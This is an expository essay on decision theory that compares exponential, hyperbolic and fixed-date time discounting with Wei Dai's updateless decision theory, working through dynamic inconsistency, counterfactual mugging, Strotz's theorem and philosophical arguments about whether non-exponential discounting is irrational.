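# Updateless Decision Theory and Time-Discounted Utility

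## Discounting, broken plans and updateless choice

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT), a theory of rational choice, on the online forum LessWrong in 2009. An agent that follows UDT decides how to act based on the beliefs it held before making its observations, and sticks to that decision even when the observations make another action look better. An agent discounts over time when it values a benefit less the longer it has to wait for it. Economists have included time discounting in their models since the 1930s.

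Time discounting and updateless decision theory both bear on plans that an agent makes and later wants to break. A discounting agent may plan to wait until next month for a larger reward, then take a smaller one sooner without having learned anything new. Dai's updateless decision theory deals with plans that an agent wants to break because it has learned something since making them.

### Discount functions

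A utility function represents an agent's preferences by assigning a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent likes better. An action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In standard decision theory, the agent takes the action with the highest expected utility.

Utility that arrives bit by bit over time calls for a further rule. Simply adding up the bits can give an infinite total for an agent that never dies, as Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, point out, and it also counts a reward today and the same reward in fifty years as equal. Paul Samuelson's discounted utility model of 1937 uses a weighted sum instead. The weights come from a discount function d, where d(t) is the weight on utility that arrives after a delay of t, and d(0) = 1, so that utility enjoyed at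 once counts in full. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, name two forms as the most prominent:

Exponential discounting: d(t) = γᵗ, with γ above 0 and at most 1

Hyperbolic discounting: d(t) = 1/(1 + kt), with k above 0

Under exponential discounting, each further unit of delay multiplies the weight by the same factor γ (at γ = 1 the agent does not discount at all). If γ is 0.95 per day, an extra day's wait reduces the weight by 5 per cent, whether that day is tomorrow or a year away. Hyperbolic weights fall steeply at first and slowly later. With k = 1, the first day of waiting halves the weight, while extending the delay from 30 days to 31 reduces it by only about 3 per cent. Economists mostly use the exponential form, though *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) notes that Samuelson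 himself stressed how arbitrary its assumptions were. Much behavioural research suggests that the hyperbolic form fits people better.

Some preferences for the near future come from uncertainty and are not discounting in this sense. Someone may choose dinner tonight over a voucher for the same dinner in a year because the restaurant might close. Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, distinguishes such caution from pure time bias, a preference about timing itself. Hardly anyone doubts that the caution is rational, but philosophers dispute whether pure time bias is. The two can have the same mathematical form. Lattimore and Hutter mention that one can read the exponential weights as those of an agent with the same chance of dying, 1 − γ, at every step.

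In both formulas, t is the time from the present, so the weight on a given date changes as that date approaches. This is delay-based discounting. An agent could instead use fixed-date discounting, which attaches weights to calendar dates and keeps them the same no matter when the agent decides. Podgorski gives a simple example of an attitude tied to dates. His Garfield minds pain on a Monday more than equal pain on any other day, and he minds it equally whether the Monday is past or future.

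### A plan that breaks as time passes

Suppose an agent weights each reward by 1/(1 + delay in days), which is the hyperbolic form with k = 1. It can have 100 units of utility on day 30 or 150 units on day 35. Both rewards are certain, so uncertainty does not affect the choice.

| Day on which the agent compares them | Value of 100 on day 30 | Value of 150 on day 35 | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
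| 0 | 100/31 = 3.23 | 150/36 = 4.17 | wait for the 150 |
| 21 | 100/10 = 10 | 150/15 = 10 | none |
| 30 | 100/1 = 100 | 150/6 = 25 | take the 100 |

On day 0 the agent plans to wait for the larger reward, but on day 30 it takes the 100. Seen from day 0, the five extra days lengthen the wait from 30 days to 35 and reduce the reward's weight by about 14 per cent, which is easily offset because the later reward is 50 per cent larger. Seen from day 30, the same five days reduce the weight to a sixth, and the larger reward no longer makes up for the delay. The passage of time alone reverses the preference on day 21.

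An exponential discounter facing the same choice never reverses its preference. The ratio of the later reward's value to the earlier one's is 1.5 × γ⁵ on every day up to day 30. With γ = 0.95, the earlier and later rewards are worth 21.5 and 24.9 on day 0, then 100 and 116 on day 30, so the agent waits. With γ = 0.9, it prefers the 100 throughout. An exponential discounter can therefore be very impatient without ever going back on a plan, and Robert Strotz proved in 1955 that no other delay-based discounting guarantees this consistency. Many people do not behave this way. Lattimore and Hutter cite the common preference for $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30 days, which the same people reverse a month later when the choice is between $100 today and $110 tomorrow.

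The fault in the hyperbolic agent is called dynamic inconsistency. An agent is dynamically inconsistent if, in some cases, it would strictly prefer in advance to commit itself to a different choice from the one it would later make (definition adapted from the entry *Updateless Decision Theory* on LessWrong's wiki). An agent can change its plans without being dynamically inconsistent. Someone who plans a picnic but stays in because of rain, for example, would never have wanted to commit herself to a picnic in the rain. The agent in the table, however, would give up as much as 0.94 units of immediate utility on day 0, the difference between 4.17 and 3.23, for a lock that kept its later self from taking the 100.

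Breaking the plan can leave the agent worse off than if it had made no plan. Skalse and Abate give the example of a gym membership, with the same weights and one step of time between events. Buying the membership has utility −1, exercising at the next step has utility −16, and the benefit one step later has utility 30. At the start, the whole sequence is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is more than the 0 for staying at home, so the agent buys the membership. Once it has done so, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1 and going home is worth 0, so it goes home without using the membership. Evaluated from the start, that outcome is worth −1, which is worse than staying at home.

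### A plan that breaks through learning

The hyperbolic agent learned nothing between day 0 and day 30. In the second kind of broken plan, the agent's knowledge changes but its utility function stays the same.

An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it holds before making the observations in question. An updateful agent uses Bayes' rule to revise those probabilities in response to everything it observes, then chooses according to the revised probabilities. Most textbooks describe rational choice this way, and in most situations the approach is uncontroversial.

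Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, devised a case where the procedure gives a strange result. With the stakes that Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, use, it runs as follows. A reliable predictor, by custom called Omega, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega works out what the agent would have done on heads, and pays it $100 if it would have handed over the $10, and nothing otherwise. The agent knows these rules and trusts Omega. The coin has landed heads, and Omega is asking for the $10. (Nesov's own version has the coin the other way round and stakes of $100 and $10,000.)

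If utility equals dollars, an updateful agent that has seen heads refuses to pay. It gives heads a probability of 1, so paying costs it $10 and refusing costs it nothing. It knows that the branch with the $100 did not occur, and it has no reputation to build because Nesov stipulates that it will never meet Omega again.

Before the toss, the same agent would have valued a disposition to pay at ½ × (−10) + ½ × 100 = $45 in expectation, and a disposition to refuse at $0. Given the chance, it would have bound itself to pay, so it meets the definition of dynamic inconsistency. Paying still has the higher expected value if Omega is fallible, provided Omega predicts either disposition correctly with the same probability and that probability is above 0.55. Nesov's agent, however, cannot commit in advance, because it first hears of the game after the toss.

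When an updateful agent would commit to paying depends on its decision theory. Evidential decision theory rates an action by how good the news would be that one is taking it. An evidential agent would commit at any time before it sees the coin, provided it regards its own choice as strongly correlated with Omega's prediction. Causal decision theory rates an action by what it brings about. According to the wiki entry, a causal agent would commit only before Omega examines it to make the prediction. After that it would refuse, even if it had not yet seen the coin, because nothing it does can change what Omega has already read. But if Omega predicts by running a copy of the agent, an agent that thinks it may be the copy has an ordinary reason to pay.

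### Choosing from the prior

Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, removes the conflict by leaving out the step that causes it. His agent never conditions on what it has observed when it scores its options. To state the rule one needs the notion of a policy, which assigns an action to every observation the agent might make (memories count as part of the observation). Write π for the agent's own policy, o for what it has observed, u for utility and Eₚ for an expected value under the prior p. "Argmax" picks out the option that makes the expression after it largest. In the notation of Demski and colleagues, slightly simplified, the rule now known as UDT 1.0 is:

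π(o) = argmax over actions a of Eₚ[ u | π(o) = a ]

After observing o, the agent takes the action with the highest expected utility, conditional on that action being its response to o and using the probabilities it held before observing o. An updateful evidential agent would use Eₚ[ u | o and π(o) = a ], which differs only in also conditioning on o. In counterfactual mugging, o is "heads, and Omega wants $10". The expected utility is $45 conditional on the agent paying in that situation and $0 conditional on it refusing, so it pays, even though it knows the coin landed heads.

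An agent like this can still learn from experience, because its policy may prescribe different actions for different observations. Dai illustrates this with an urn of five red and five white balls, drawn without replacement. Before each draw, the agent must state a probability that the next ball is red, and it is scored for accuracy. The best policy, as judged before the first draw, is to state the share of red balls among those that remain. After one red draw that share is 4/9, the same probability Bayes' rule gives. Updateless and updateful choice differ when, as with Omega, what the agent would do after one observation affects what it receives after another.

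The agent's choice depends heavily on its prior. Readers of Nesov's post imagined a rival being, No-mega, that pays agents who would have refused Omega. If No-mega pays $100 and the prior gives it probability p and Omega probability 1 − p, a policy of paying Omega is worth 45 × (1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth 100 × p. Paying is therefore better only if p is below 9/29, or about 31 per cent, a threshold that one commenter on the post also reached. An updateless agent facing Omega must still account for No-mega, even though it can see that No-mega did not appear.

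Dai revised the rule in 2010 because UDT 1.0 chooses the response to each observation separately, so an agent's responses can fail to coordinate. Demski and colleagues give an example in which an agent presses a red or green button, loses its memory of the press, is told that it is now on its second turn, and presses again. It earns $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. It knows these terms throughout. The agent should press green both times, but UDT 1.0 treats "first turn" and "second turn" as different observations and chooses each press separately, using the prior to estimate the other. If the agent assigns a probability above two-thirds to its other press being red, and treats the two presses as independent, red has the higher expected utility on both turns and the agent earns only $5. UDT 1.1 evaluates complete policies, so it compares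 pressing green on both turns with pressing red on both turns and chooses green, which earns $10.

The revised formula, with f standing for any policy the agent could have, is:

π = argmax over policies f of Eₚ[ u | π = f ]

The agent finds the policy with the highest expected utility under the prior, then does whatever that policy prescribes for the observation it has received. McAllister (2011) notes in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* that the calculation of the policy does not depend on any input. The agent can therefore do it once and then look up its answers, and no observation can change the policy. Demski and colleagues think it is unfeasible to build a powerful agent that computes all its responses in one big calculation, and they find UDT 1.0 more promising in this respect. Both versions also need a way to estimate the consequences of a given response. In general, this requires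 handling uncertainty about mathematical facts, a problem Dai left open.

The wiki entry introduces hyperbolic discounting and counterfactual mugging together as sources of dynamic inconsistency, and both fit its definition, but it mentions exponential discounting as a fix for the first and offers UDT for the second. The discounting agent's weights change between day 0 and day 30, while its beliefs stay the same. In counterfactual mugging, the agent's beliefs change between the toss and the request for $10, and discount weights play no part. Dai's formulas keep the beliefs fixed by using p, but they don't specify which day's discount weights go into the utility function, u. Can an agent that will prefer the 100 on day 30 keep to its plan by choosing a policy from its prior, or does its utility function have to change?

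## Which ways of discounting keep plans stable

The hyperbolic agent would keep its plan if its utility function used some other discount weights. It would then not want to take the 100 on day 30, and it could keep choosing in the ordinary, updateful way. By Strotz's theorem, exponential weights are the only delay-based weights that guarantee stable plans.

### Strotz's theorem

Suppose an agent can have reward A on one date or a larger reward B that arrives h days later. When the earlier date is x days away, the agent values the two rewards at A × d(x) and B × d(x + h), where d is its discount function. It prefers to wait if

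d(x + h) / d(x) > A / B

The right-hand side is fixed, but the left-hand side, the weight of the later date relative to the earlier one, can change because x falls by 1 every day until the earlier date arrives. If it takes different values on two days, some pair of rewards has a ratio A/B between those values, and the agent will change its mind about that pair. For the hyperbolic agent choosing between 100 on day 30 and 150 on day 35, the relative weight is 31/36 (about 0.86) on day 0 and 1/6 (about 0.17) on day 30, and the ratio of the rewards, 0.67, lies between them. With 150 on offer for day 35, any reward between 25 and 129 on day 30 would make the agent reverse its choice.

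An agent that never reverses, whatever the rewards, must therefore have a relative weight that does not depend on x. At x = 0 the relative weight is d(h)/d(0), which equals d(h) because d(0) = 1. It must have the same value at every other x, so

d(x + h) = d(x) × d(h)

If h = 1 and we write γ for d(1), the equation gives d(2) = γ², d(3) = γ³ and in general d(x) = γˣ, which is exponential discounting. Conversely, exponential weights make the relative weight γʰ on every day, so preferences never reverse. Strotz treated time as continuous, and there too only exponential functions pass the test. The equation does not determine γ, which could even be above 1 for an agent that values later rewards more.

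The theorem shows that every other delay-based discount function leads to a reversal in some possible choice, but not that the agent will ever face that choice. Callender (2021), in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, compares the exponential weights 1, 0.5 and 0.25 with the non-exponential weights 1, 0.5 and 0.24. If the periods are long enough, the agent dies before the difference matters. Even if it lives to the third period, it may never be offered a trade in which the difference of 0.01 would change its choice.

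### Weights that change with age

Strotz assumed that the agent applies the same function of delay all its life. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, drop this assumption and give the agent a separate list of weights for every time step. Write dₖ(t) for the weight that the agent, at step k, puts on a reward at step t. They prove that its plans are consistent in every environment if and only if, for each k, there is a positive number αₖ such that

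dₖ(t) = αₖ × d₁(t) for every t from k onwards

For its plans to stay stable, the agent must use the same list of weights at every age, though it may multiply the whole list by a constant, since that scales the value of every option equally. To show that this condition is necessary, Lattimore and Hutter use a choice between a reward of r at one date and a reward of 1 at a later date. Suppose the ratio of the later date's weight to the earlier date's is different at step k than at step 1. They set r halfway between the two ratios, and the agent then prefers one reward at step 1 and the other at step k. The result also covers whole policies, because their environments can include chance and new observations.

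Strotz's theorem follows from comparing the agent's weights at steps 1 and 2. If weights depend only on delay, the agent at step 2 gives step t + 1 the same weight, d₁(t), that it gave step t at step 1. Consistency requires that weight to equal α₂ × d₁(t + 1). Each weight in the original list is therefore 1/α₂ times the one before it, so the list is exponential.

The wider setting matters because people seem to become more far-sighted as they grow up. Children plan a few months ahead, and adults think about retirement. The theorem allows an agent to become more patient as long as the relative weights of all future dates stay the same. Lattimore and Hutter's example is power discounting, in which a reward at step t has weight 1/tᵝ, with β above 1. Such an agent effectively looks ahead a number of steps that grows in proportion to its age, yet it never wants to break a plan.

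### Delays and dates

The hyperbolic shape alone therefore does not cause reversals. A commenter on Phil Goetz's LessWrong post *Is your time-discounting function a value, or a value parameter?* explains this with two formulas. Delay-based weights have the form f(t − now), where t is the date of the event, and only an exponential f prevents reversals. Fixed-date weights have the form f(t), and any f prevents reversals, even one with randomly chosen values, because the weight of each event stays the same as time passes.

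The choice between 100 on day 30 and 150 on day 35 shows how these schemes differ. Each cell below gives the value of the 100, then the value of the 150.

| Weights | Valued on day 0 | Valued on day 25 | Valued on day 30 | Choice on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 per day of delay | 21.5, 24.9 | 77.4, 89.8 | 100, 116 | wait |
| 0.90 per day of delay | 4.24, 3.75 | 59.0, 52.3 | 100, 88.6 | take the 100 |
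| 1/(1 + date) | 3.23, 4.17 | 3.23, 4.17 | 3.23, 4.17 | wait |
| No discounting | 100, 150 | 100, 150 | 100, 150 | wait |
| Fixed lifetime: 1 up to day 40, then 0 | 100, 150 | 100, 150 | 100, 150 | wait |
| Sliding horizon: 1 for today and the next 9 days, then 0 | 0, 0 | 100, 0 | 100, 150 | wait |

Only the agent with the sliding horizon changes its mind. On day 25 the 150 lies beyond its horizon, so it would commit to taking the 100. A day later the 150 is within its horizon, so it prefers to wait. The agent with the fixed lifetime also ignores everything after a certain point, but that point is a fixed date that doesn't move as time passes.

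An exponential agent waits if γ is above about 0.922 and takes the 100 if γ is lower. So making the hyperbolic agent exponential could cause it to abandon its day-0 plan. No γ preserves all its day-0 preferences. On day 0 it prefers 100 at once to 150 the next day, which requires a γ below 0.667. It also prefers 150 on day 35 to 100 on day 30, which requires a γ above 0.922. The weights 1/(1 + date) preserve both preferences because they are the weights it had on day 0.

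### How much a small inconsistency costs

Lattimore and Hutter use a stopping game to show how badly an agent with a sliding horizon can do. At each step the agent either stops and collects a reward or continues and gets nothing for that step. The reward for stopping is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. An agent that counts only the current step and the next one always prefers to continue now and stop at the next step. It reasons the same way at every step, so it never collects anything. An agent that discounts exponentially with γ = 0.9 stops at the third step and gets 3/4. An agent with a fixed lifetime of 100 steps continues to the last step and gets 100/101.

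Sliding horizons are nevertheless common, because a program often has time to calculate only a certain number of steps ahead. Many game-playing programs work this way and seldom suffer much for it, presumably, Lattimore and Hutter suggest, because few strategic games reward endless postponement. The two also prove a general limit on the damage. They define regret as the value that the agent could have had under the policy it preferred at step 1, minus the value of what it in fact does, with both values calculated from the weights of step 1. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. For each step k, let Δₖ be the total difference between the weights the agent uses at step k and those it uses at step k + 1, added up over all dates from k + 1 onwards. Then

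regret ≤ ε + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₜ₋₁

where t is the first step from which no policy can expect to earn more than ε by the original weights. One has to write the lists on a common scale before comparing them. Exponential weights written as γ to the power of the delay shift every day even though the agent's plans do not, but if one writes them as γᵗ at every step, the differences vanish.

Rounding errors in consistent weights and a sufficiently distant cut-off therefore do little harm. If an exponential agent with γ = 0.95 looks only 100 steps ahead, the bound on its regret is about 0.12, compared with the 19 it could earn at most over its whole life. But the bound is a sum over steps, so small differences can add up over a long life. Lattimore and Hutter construct a case in which regret nearly reaches the bound. Their agent ignores the reward of the current step and counts all later ones in full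 until a deadline. It keeps passing up a good stream of rewards for a slightly better one that would start a step later, and it ends with nothing that it valued at the start.

### What each repair costs

Exponential discounting makes the distant future almost worthless. At a factor of 0.95 per day, one unit of utility today is worth about 135 million units a year from now. At 0.95 per year, it is worth about 137 billion units in 500 years. This also limits how much an agent will learn. Lattimore and Hutter mention the problem of choosing repeatedly among slot machines with unknown payout rates. An agent that discounts exponentially eventually stops experimenting, because the benefit of knowing more would arrive too late to count for much. Its losses, compared with always playing the best machine, then grow in proportion to time, whereas with other methods they grow only logarithmically.

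Fixed-date weights avoid that steep decline but depend on an arbitrary day zero. Suppose someone offers the 1/(1 + date) agent a choice between 100 at once and 150 in five days. On day 0 it takes the 100. On day 9 it is indifferent, and from day 10 on it waits, although only the date has changed. Two agents that differ only in when they started counting could disagree about any choice that involves a delay.

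Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, objects to this feature. He describes the same weights as those of a person who becomes more patient with age, at exactly the rate needed to keep her plans stable. At the start, she would accept a third less well-being to have it tomorrow instead of the day after, but only a tenth less to have it in eight days instead of nine. When the eighth day is tomorrow, she would still give up only a tenth to avoid a day's delay. Ahmed grants that her plans are stable, but he sees no reason why how long she has already lived should affect how much she cares about her future.

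One case that Ahmed discusses in a footnote does supply a reason. In 1998 Peter Sozou imagined an agent that faces a constant but unknown risk of death. For a suitable prior over the risk, the agent's chance of surviving another T days is 1/(1 + T) at the start, which looks like hyperbolic discounting. Each day that it survives is evidence that the risk is low. After t days, its chance of surviving another T is (1 + t)/(1 + t + T), which is the original weight for that date, 1/(1 + t + T), multiplied by a constant. Sozou concluded that the agent would reverse its preferences, but Ahmed points out that it would not, because its growing confidence makes it more patient. Day zero is no longer arbitrary, since it is the day the evidence begins. However, this is not pure time bias, because the agent discounts later rewards only for the risk that it won't live to enjoy them.

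An agent that does not discount at all needs no day zero. But if it may live forever, its total utility can be infinite, and then it cannot rank two units of utility a day above one. In the stopping game it has no best policy, because stopping one step later is always better and never stopping earns nothing. Lattimore and Hutter therefore apply their theorems only where the value the agent can still obtain shrinks to zero over time, whatever it does. The weights 1/(1 + date) need the same restriction, because their sum, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows without limit. Raising 1 + date to a power slightly above 1 removes the problem, and in the example the agent still waits for the 150.

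A fixed lifetime also keeps the sums finite, but the agent has to know its last day in advance. If that day is day 34, the agent plans to take the 100 and does so, since it gives no weight to the 150 one day later.

### Error or value

The hyperbolic agent might reply that it does not need repairing, because caring more about the near future than the far future, in a particular proportion, may be one of its values. Goetz rejects this reply with the rule of thumb that if something is mathematically wrong, it is an error, not a value. He holds that every form of discounting other than exponential leads to inconsistencies, so an agent that discounts in any other way is mistaken.

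The replies to Goetz raise two objections. The first is that "inconsistent" has two meanings. An agent whose preferences reverse wants one thing on day 0 and another on day 30, but it does not contradict itself as someone who believes that 1 + 1 = 3 does. Calling the reversal an error requires the further premise that reversals are bad in themselves. Goetz answers that he needs to think about it. The second objection is that weights fixed to absolute time avoid reversals without being exponential. The commenter adds that humans do not discount this way, but that one could program an AI to do so. Goetz doubts that this would work, but Lattimore and Hutter's theorem proves that it does. His claim can therefore hold only for delay-based discounting, and even there it needs an argument that reversals are bad.

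The usual argument is that other people can exploit them. Ahmed gives an example with deliberately extreme numbers. Alice's weights depend on delay. She values a unit of well-being on Thursday at 0.8 Wednesday units when Wednesday is two days away, but at only 0.2 when Wednesday is tomorrow. On Monday she expects 60 units on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday. Someone offers her 30 extra Thursday units for 20 of her Wednesday units, and she accepts because the 30 are worth 24 Wednesday units to her. On Tuesday she is offered 10 extra Wednesday units for 40 of her Thursday units, and she accepts because the 40 are now worth only 8 Wednesday units to her.

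| | Wednesday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 60 |
| After Monday's trade | 40 | 90 |
| After Tuesday's trade | 50 | 50 |

Alice has lost 10 units on both Wednesday and Thursday and gained nothing on any other day. Ahmed proves that such a pair of trades exists against anyone whose delay-based weights are not exponential. He adds that foresight would not save her. In this example, if she refused on Monday but still accepted on Tuesday, she would end with 70 units on Wednesday and 20 on Thursday. On Monday she values that at 86 Wednesday units, against 90 for the 50 and 50 she gets from making both trades, so she makes the first trade even though she can see the second one coming. She values the original schedule at 108, so she would pay for a lock that kept her from trading on Tuesday.

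Callender doubts that this makes Alice irrational. To profit from her, someone must know that her preferences will change and at what prices she will trade, and she may reasonably expect never to meet such a person. Philosophers have long raised the same objection to Dutch books, the sets of bets that guarantee a loss to anyone whose probabilities are incoherent. The objection has some force against the story of the clever trader but less against reversals in general, because a hyperbolic agent who buys a gym membership and never uses it loses out with no trader involved, as does the agent that never stops in Lattimore and Hutter's game. These cases show that delay-based discounting can defeat the agent's own aims. Whether that makes the discounting mistaken depends partly on how good the agent's reasons for it are.

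### A reason for caring less about later selves

Derek Parfit offered what Ahmed regards as the best reason for discounting. Parfit held that a person has special grounds to care about her future self because of the direct psychological links between them, such as lasting memories and character traits. Many of these links fade over the years, so she can rationally care less about her well-being in the distant future, even if she is certain that she will be there to enjoy it.

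Ahmed's answer depends on the rates at which the links fade. Suppose half of Alice's present links are memories and half are traits, and that she loses 50 per cent of the memories and 20 per cent of the traits each day. After T days the surviving share is 0.5 × 0.5ᵀ + 0.5 × 0.8ᵀ. If she weights her future well-being by that share, a unit in two days is worth 0.68 of a unit tomorrow, but a unit in three days is worth 0.72 of a unit in two days, because the links that fade quickly go first and the rest fade slowly. Ahmed compares this with a lump of metal that is half polonium and half uranium, in which the polonium soon decays and the uranium remains. A mixture of exponential curves with different rates is not exponential. Alice recounts the links from each present moment, so her weights depend on delay, and a trader can exploit her with the trades above.

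Parfit's reason would justify exponential discounting only for a person whose links all faded at the same rate. Fixing her weights to dates would not help Alice either, because the links between her and her future self do not depend on what day it is. Ahmed concludes that Parfit's argument supports a form of discounting that is plausibly irrational. A defender of Parfit could instead conclude that if fading links are a good reason to care less, some rational people are open to exploitation. Ahmed's wording is compatible with this reply, since he treats exploitability as grounds for calling a preference irrational, not as proof that it is.

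### The dispute over the exponential norm

Callender builds the best argument he can for the view that rational discounting must be exponential, and then rejects it. The argument uses three conditions from the economist Yoram Halevy on how an agent ranks two dated rewards. Stationarity holds if delaying both rewards by the same amount does not change how the agent ranks them on a given day. Consistency holds if the agent ranks them the same way on whatever day it considers them. Invariance holds if the ranking stays the same when the rewards and the day of judgement all move by the same amount. Any two of these conditions imply the third. Delay-based hyperbolic weights satisfy Invariance but not Stationarity, so they violate Consistency. The weights 1/(1 + date) satisfy only Consistency, and exponential weights satisfy all three.

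In this argument, the threat of exploitation supports Consistency. Invariance is supported by an idea found in Henry Sidgwick and John Rawls, that when something happens is not in itself a reason to care more or less about it. Together, Consistency and Invariance imply Stationarity, which makes discounting exponential under some standard assumptions about utility.

The distinction between the conditions also affects how to interpret the evidence about people. Most experimenters ask subjects on a single day to choose between $100 now and $120 in a week, and between $100 in a year and $120 in a year and a week. Someone who chooses the $100 in the first case and the $120 in the second violates Stationarity but has not changed her mind. Callender reports that Janssens, Kramer and Swart (2017) asked such questions on two dates in a field experiment in rural Nigeria. Of the participants, 43.4 per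 cent violated Consistency, but only about half of those also violated Stationarity, and violations of Invariance were the most common. Inconsistent choices were also associated with cash shortages after unexpected losses of income. Changing a plan after such a loss can be sensible. A hyperbolic curve measured on one day is therefore weak evidence that a person will break her plans.

Callender argues against Consistency on the grounds that people change. Someone who buys a bright orange car because she wanted one ten years ago seems odd, not rational. He argues against Invariance on the grounds that time can't be separated from what happens in it. In our world, the passing of time always comes with processes such as aging, expecting to die and learning things. A being that experienced time without these processes would be so unlike us that its preferences would tell us little about our own.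 He grants that the exponential norm is reasonable over a short, stable period, such as the night between setting an alarm and hearing it ring.

A later paper, *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality*, defends the norm using two principles of neutrality about time. It derives Consistency from the principle that it should not matter whether an event is past, present or future, and Invariance from the principle that the event's calendar date should not matter. Birthdays seem to refute the second principle, since champagne is worth more on the day than afterwards. The paper favours a reply it attributes to the philosopher Katie Steele, that birthday champagne is a different good from ordinary champagne, so the preference belongs in the utility of the outcome and not in the discount function. The norm then rules out only preferences that flip merely because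 the present has moved, which are harder to defend. The same reasoning would also put the weights 1/(1 + date) into the utility function, so the fixed-date agent would no longer count as a discounter in the disputed sense.

The defence allows any constant discount rate, including zero, and may hold only for people whose preferences are stable. Its two principles also allow the time between two rewards to matter. A stricter principle of neutrality that ignored this interval too would rule out discounting altogether. Anyone who accepts the derivation because timing seems irrelevant has some reason to accept the stricter principle as well. According to the paper, this would probably require giving up the view, common among economists, that a single preference cannot be irrational by itself.

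In the working paper *From Anticipations to Present Bias*, which Callender quotes, Galperti and Strulovici (2014) trace non-exponential discounting to the way people look forward. They regard anticipated consumption as radically different from actual consumption, because the agent only imagines it. Suppose, for example, that an agent's well-being today is today's pleasure plus half of tomorrow's well-being. Tomorrow's well-being already includes half of the next day's, and so on, so the weights on successive days' pleasures are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, which is exponential. If the agent also cares directly about the day after tomorrow and adds a tenth of that day's well-being, the weights become 1, 0.5, 0.35 and 0.225. The first day of waiting then removes half the value, and the second removes only 30 per cent. If the agent applies this rule afresh every day, its weights depend on delay,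 and Strotz's theorem guarantees that some of its preferences will reverse. In this model, an agent discounts exponentially only if it cares about later days solely through tomorrow's well-being. Anyone who calls every other agent mistaken would have to explain what is wrong with caring directly about the day after tomorrow.

Changing tastes also make it harder to justify a fixed schedule of weights. Lattimore and Hutter's condition describes agents whose later weights already agree with their earlier ones. Someone who cared little about old age at 20 and cares about it a great deal at 60 can't use the condition to choose between the schedules she favoured at those ages, because her plans would be stable from the day she adopted either one.

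## What an updateless agent does with discounted utility

The hyperbolic agent could also keep its discount weights and change how it decides. Informal accounts of updateless decision theory (UDT) suggest that this could work. Under UDT, as Demski and colleagues describe it, an agent asks what action it would have wanted to commit to if it had considered that it might end up in its present situation. According to the wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory*, an updateless agent should behave as if it had made every commitment it would have liked to make. On day 0 the hyperbolic agent would have liked to commit to waiting for the 150, so on either description it should wait on day 30.

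Whether the agent waits depends on which day's utility function it uses, which these descriptions don't specify. An agent with delay-based weights has a different utility function every day, and Dai's formulas use only one.

### Earlier beliefs, earlier utilities

The standpoint is the moment whose beliefs, utility function or both the agent uses to score its policies. Write E₀ for an expected value under the beliefs the agent held at the standpoint, u₀ for the utility function it had then, and uₙ for the one it has now. After observing o, an agent that goes back to its earlier beliefs can follow either of two rules:

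Rule (a), earlier beliefs with the present utility function: take the action a with the highest E₀[ uₙ | π(o) = a ]

Rule (b), earlier beliefs with the earlier utility function: take the action a with the highest E₀[ u₀ | π(o) = a ]

The agent knew from day 0 that it would be able to choose between 100 on day 30 and 150 on day 35, so going back to its day-0 beliefs changes no probabilities. Under rule (a), the agent on day 30 still values the 100 at 100 and the 150 at 25, and it takes the 100. Under rule (b), it values them at 3.23 and 4.17, and it waits for the 150. It would also wait if it combined its day-30 beliefs with its day-0 utility function, so it keeps its plan because of the change in utility function, not the change in beliefs.

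Counterfactual mugging is the reverse case. Utility equals dollars both before and after the toss, so u₀ and uₙ are the same function, and the agent pays only if it uses the beliefs it held before it saw heads.

| Beliefs | Utility function | 100 or 150, on day 30 | Counterfactual mugging, after heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | take the 100 | refuse |
| earlier | present | take the 100 | pay |
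| present | earlier | wait | refuse |
| earlier | earlier | wait | pay |

The only thing the agent has learned by day 30 is that it is now day 30, since on day 0 it already knew what would happen on every later date under each of its options. Learning the current date matters to the agent only because its utility function refers to the present. An agent with weights attached to calendar dates would learn the same thing and have no reason to change its choice.

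An agent following rule (b) can still abandon its first plan when it gets bad news, because its policy covers every observation it might make. Suppose the agent discovers on day 29 that the 150 will arrive only with probability q. By the weights of day 0, waiting is now worth 4.17 × q and the 100 is worth 3.23, so the agent waits if q is above 24/31, or about 77 per cent, and otherwise takes the 100. By the weights of day 30, it would take the 100 even if q were 1. If the agent knows that money will matter more to it in a month when it is short of cash, u₀ can assign more utility to the same sum in that case, so the utility function does not have to change when the agent's circumstances do.

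### Which earlier day

Rule (b) needs a particular day to go back to, and the choice of day can decide the outcome. From a standpoint on day s, no later than day 30, the 100 is worth 100/(31 − s) and the 150 is worth 150/(36 − s). The agent waits if

150 × (31 − s) > 100 × (36 − s)

which simplifies to 1,050 > 50 × s, or s < 21. An agent that uses the weights of day 20 waits, and an agent that uses the weights of day 22 takes the 100. Day 21 is also the day on which the ordinary hyperbolic agent changes its mind, because both agents compare the same two fractions.

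The same steps give a threshold for any reward A and any larger reward B that comes h days later. With the weights 1/(1 + delay), the agent waits if the standpoint lies more than

A × h / (B − A) − 1

days before the earlier reward. For 100 and 150 with a gap of five days, that is 500/50 − 1 = 9 days, and nine days before day 30 is day 21. If the later reward is only 110, the threshold rises to 49 days. The standpoint then has to precede day 0, and an agent that goes back only to day 0 takes the 100.

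A hyperbolic agent becomes more patient when it evaluates the choice from an earlier standpoint. From a thousand days before the earlier reward, the five extra days reduce the later reward's weight by about half a per cent, so the agent would wait for anything above about 100.5. If it goes back far enough, it hardly discounts between the two dates. The standpoint makes no difference to an exponential agent, since the relative weight of two dates is the same on every day. An early standpoint doesn't help the agent with the ten-day sliding horizon, because on day 0 both rewards lie beyond its horizon and have weight 0, so rule (b) gives it no reason to choose either.

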